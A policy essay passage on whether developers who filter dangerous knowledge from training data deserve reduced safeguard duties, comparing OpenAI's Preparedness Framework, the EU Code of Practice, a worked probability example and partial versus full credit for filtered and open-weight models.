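Developers already require fewer safeguards for some models that lack a dangerous capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in 2025, requires safeguards against severe harm before the company deploys a model that reaches its "High" level. A model below that level doesn't need them, whether its developers filtered its training data or it is weak overall. Threshold quantities for hazardous chemicals work in much the same way.

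A capability threshold depends on tests that might miss a dangerous ability, though. In 2025, some developers added safeguards because they could not rule out such an ability, which in effect put the burden of proof on themselves.

The EU's Code of Practice, as published in July 2025, contains similar relief. It exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model is already free to download. It also lets a provider skip independent external evaluation of a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been fully assessed. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the assessed model on relevant benchmarks and have no known differences likely to increase the risk.

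Both provisions can apply to a less capable model regardless of why it is less capable, so an old or small model could benefit from both, as could a filtered one. The security exemption would rarely help a developer who had removed a single dangerous skill from an otherwise leading model, because it is based on a comparison of overall capabilities. The provision on outside evaluation would suit that developer better because it applies to one risk at a time.

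### How much extra should design count?

A developer who filters training data already gets some credit if the filter lowers the model's scores enough. Whether an assessor should give extra credit for the design itself is a separate question, and there are reasonable arguments for several answers.

The argument against giving extra credit for filtering training data is that the scores already include the filter's effect. If two models do equally badly after the same determined attempts to make them dangerous, they seem equally safe, and extra credit for one model's training data would count the same evidence twice. Judging models by their scores alone is close to what OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It also gives developers no reason to advertise a filter that does little.

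Tests don't cover everything, so a model's design can be evidence about what they missed. Suppose that, before testing, an assessor thinks a strong unfiltered model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous ability and a well-filtered one has a 10% chance. Suppose also that the tests miss the ability in 20% of the models that have it. If neither model shows the ability in testing, the chance that it is there anyway is about 17% for the unfiltered model and 2% for the filtered one.

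These numbers are invented. A developer would have to justify the 10% in particular, using twin models and attempts to make the model re-derive what it was never taught. The advantage also shrinks when users can supply the missing material, because the filter then has little effect on what the model can do.

It can be argued from this that a developer should get partial credit, meaning that the assessor would count the design as evidence and lighten some duties within stated operating limits. For example, a company that keeps a filtered model's weights private might need less intensive monitoring of virology questions, as long as it offered no web search and no fine-tuning on customers' data. It would keep its other safeguards, as the AP1000 reactor kept its pumps, and would lose the relief if it added a search tool. Partial credit fits the evidence better than an all-or-nothing rule, but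 somebody has to check that the company stays within the limits. Nobody can do that for a model with open weights, so its credit would have to rest only on how difficult it is to restore the removed capability.

Full credit would excuse the developer from any further safeguards against the named hazard. This would give developers a reason to filter, which costs money and removes some useful knowledge. A developer who must build every other safeguard anyway has little reason to do it. Open-weight developers can also argue that a regulator who gives no credit for removing capabilities from the weights is close to refusing open release altogether, since few other safeguards still work after the weights are released.

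That consequence doesn't make the evidence any stronger. If a filter gets full credit and then fails, no other safeguard remains. Full credit seems reasonable for a model that cannot express the dangerous task, such as one that only sorts photographs of potholes. For a filtered language model, outsiders would have to confirm, at full size, that the filter holds by a large margin against a well-funded attacker. The published studies don't come near that standard, and unlearning is even further from it.

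Kimi K3.1 Pro would earn no relief for cyberattacks under any of these approaches, because it is still capable of them. Moonshot would deserve some recognition for publishing the comparison, since assessors will need many more like it to decide how much credit a filter should earn.
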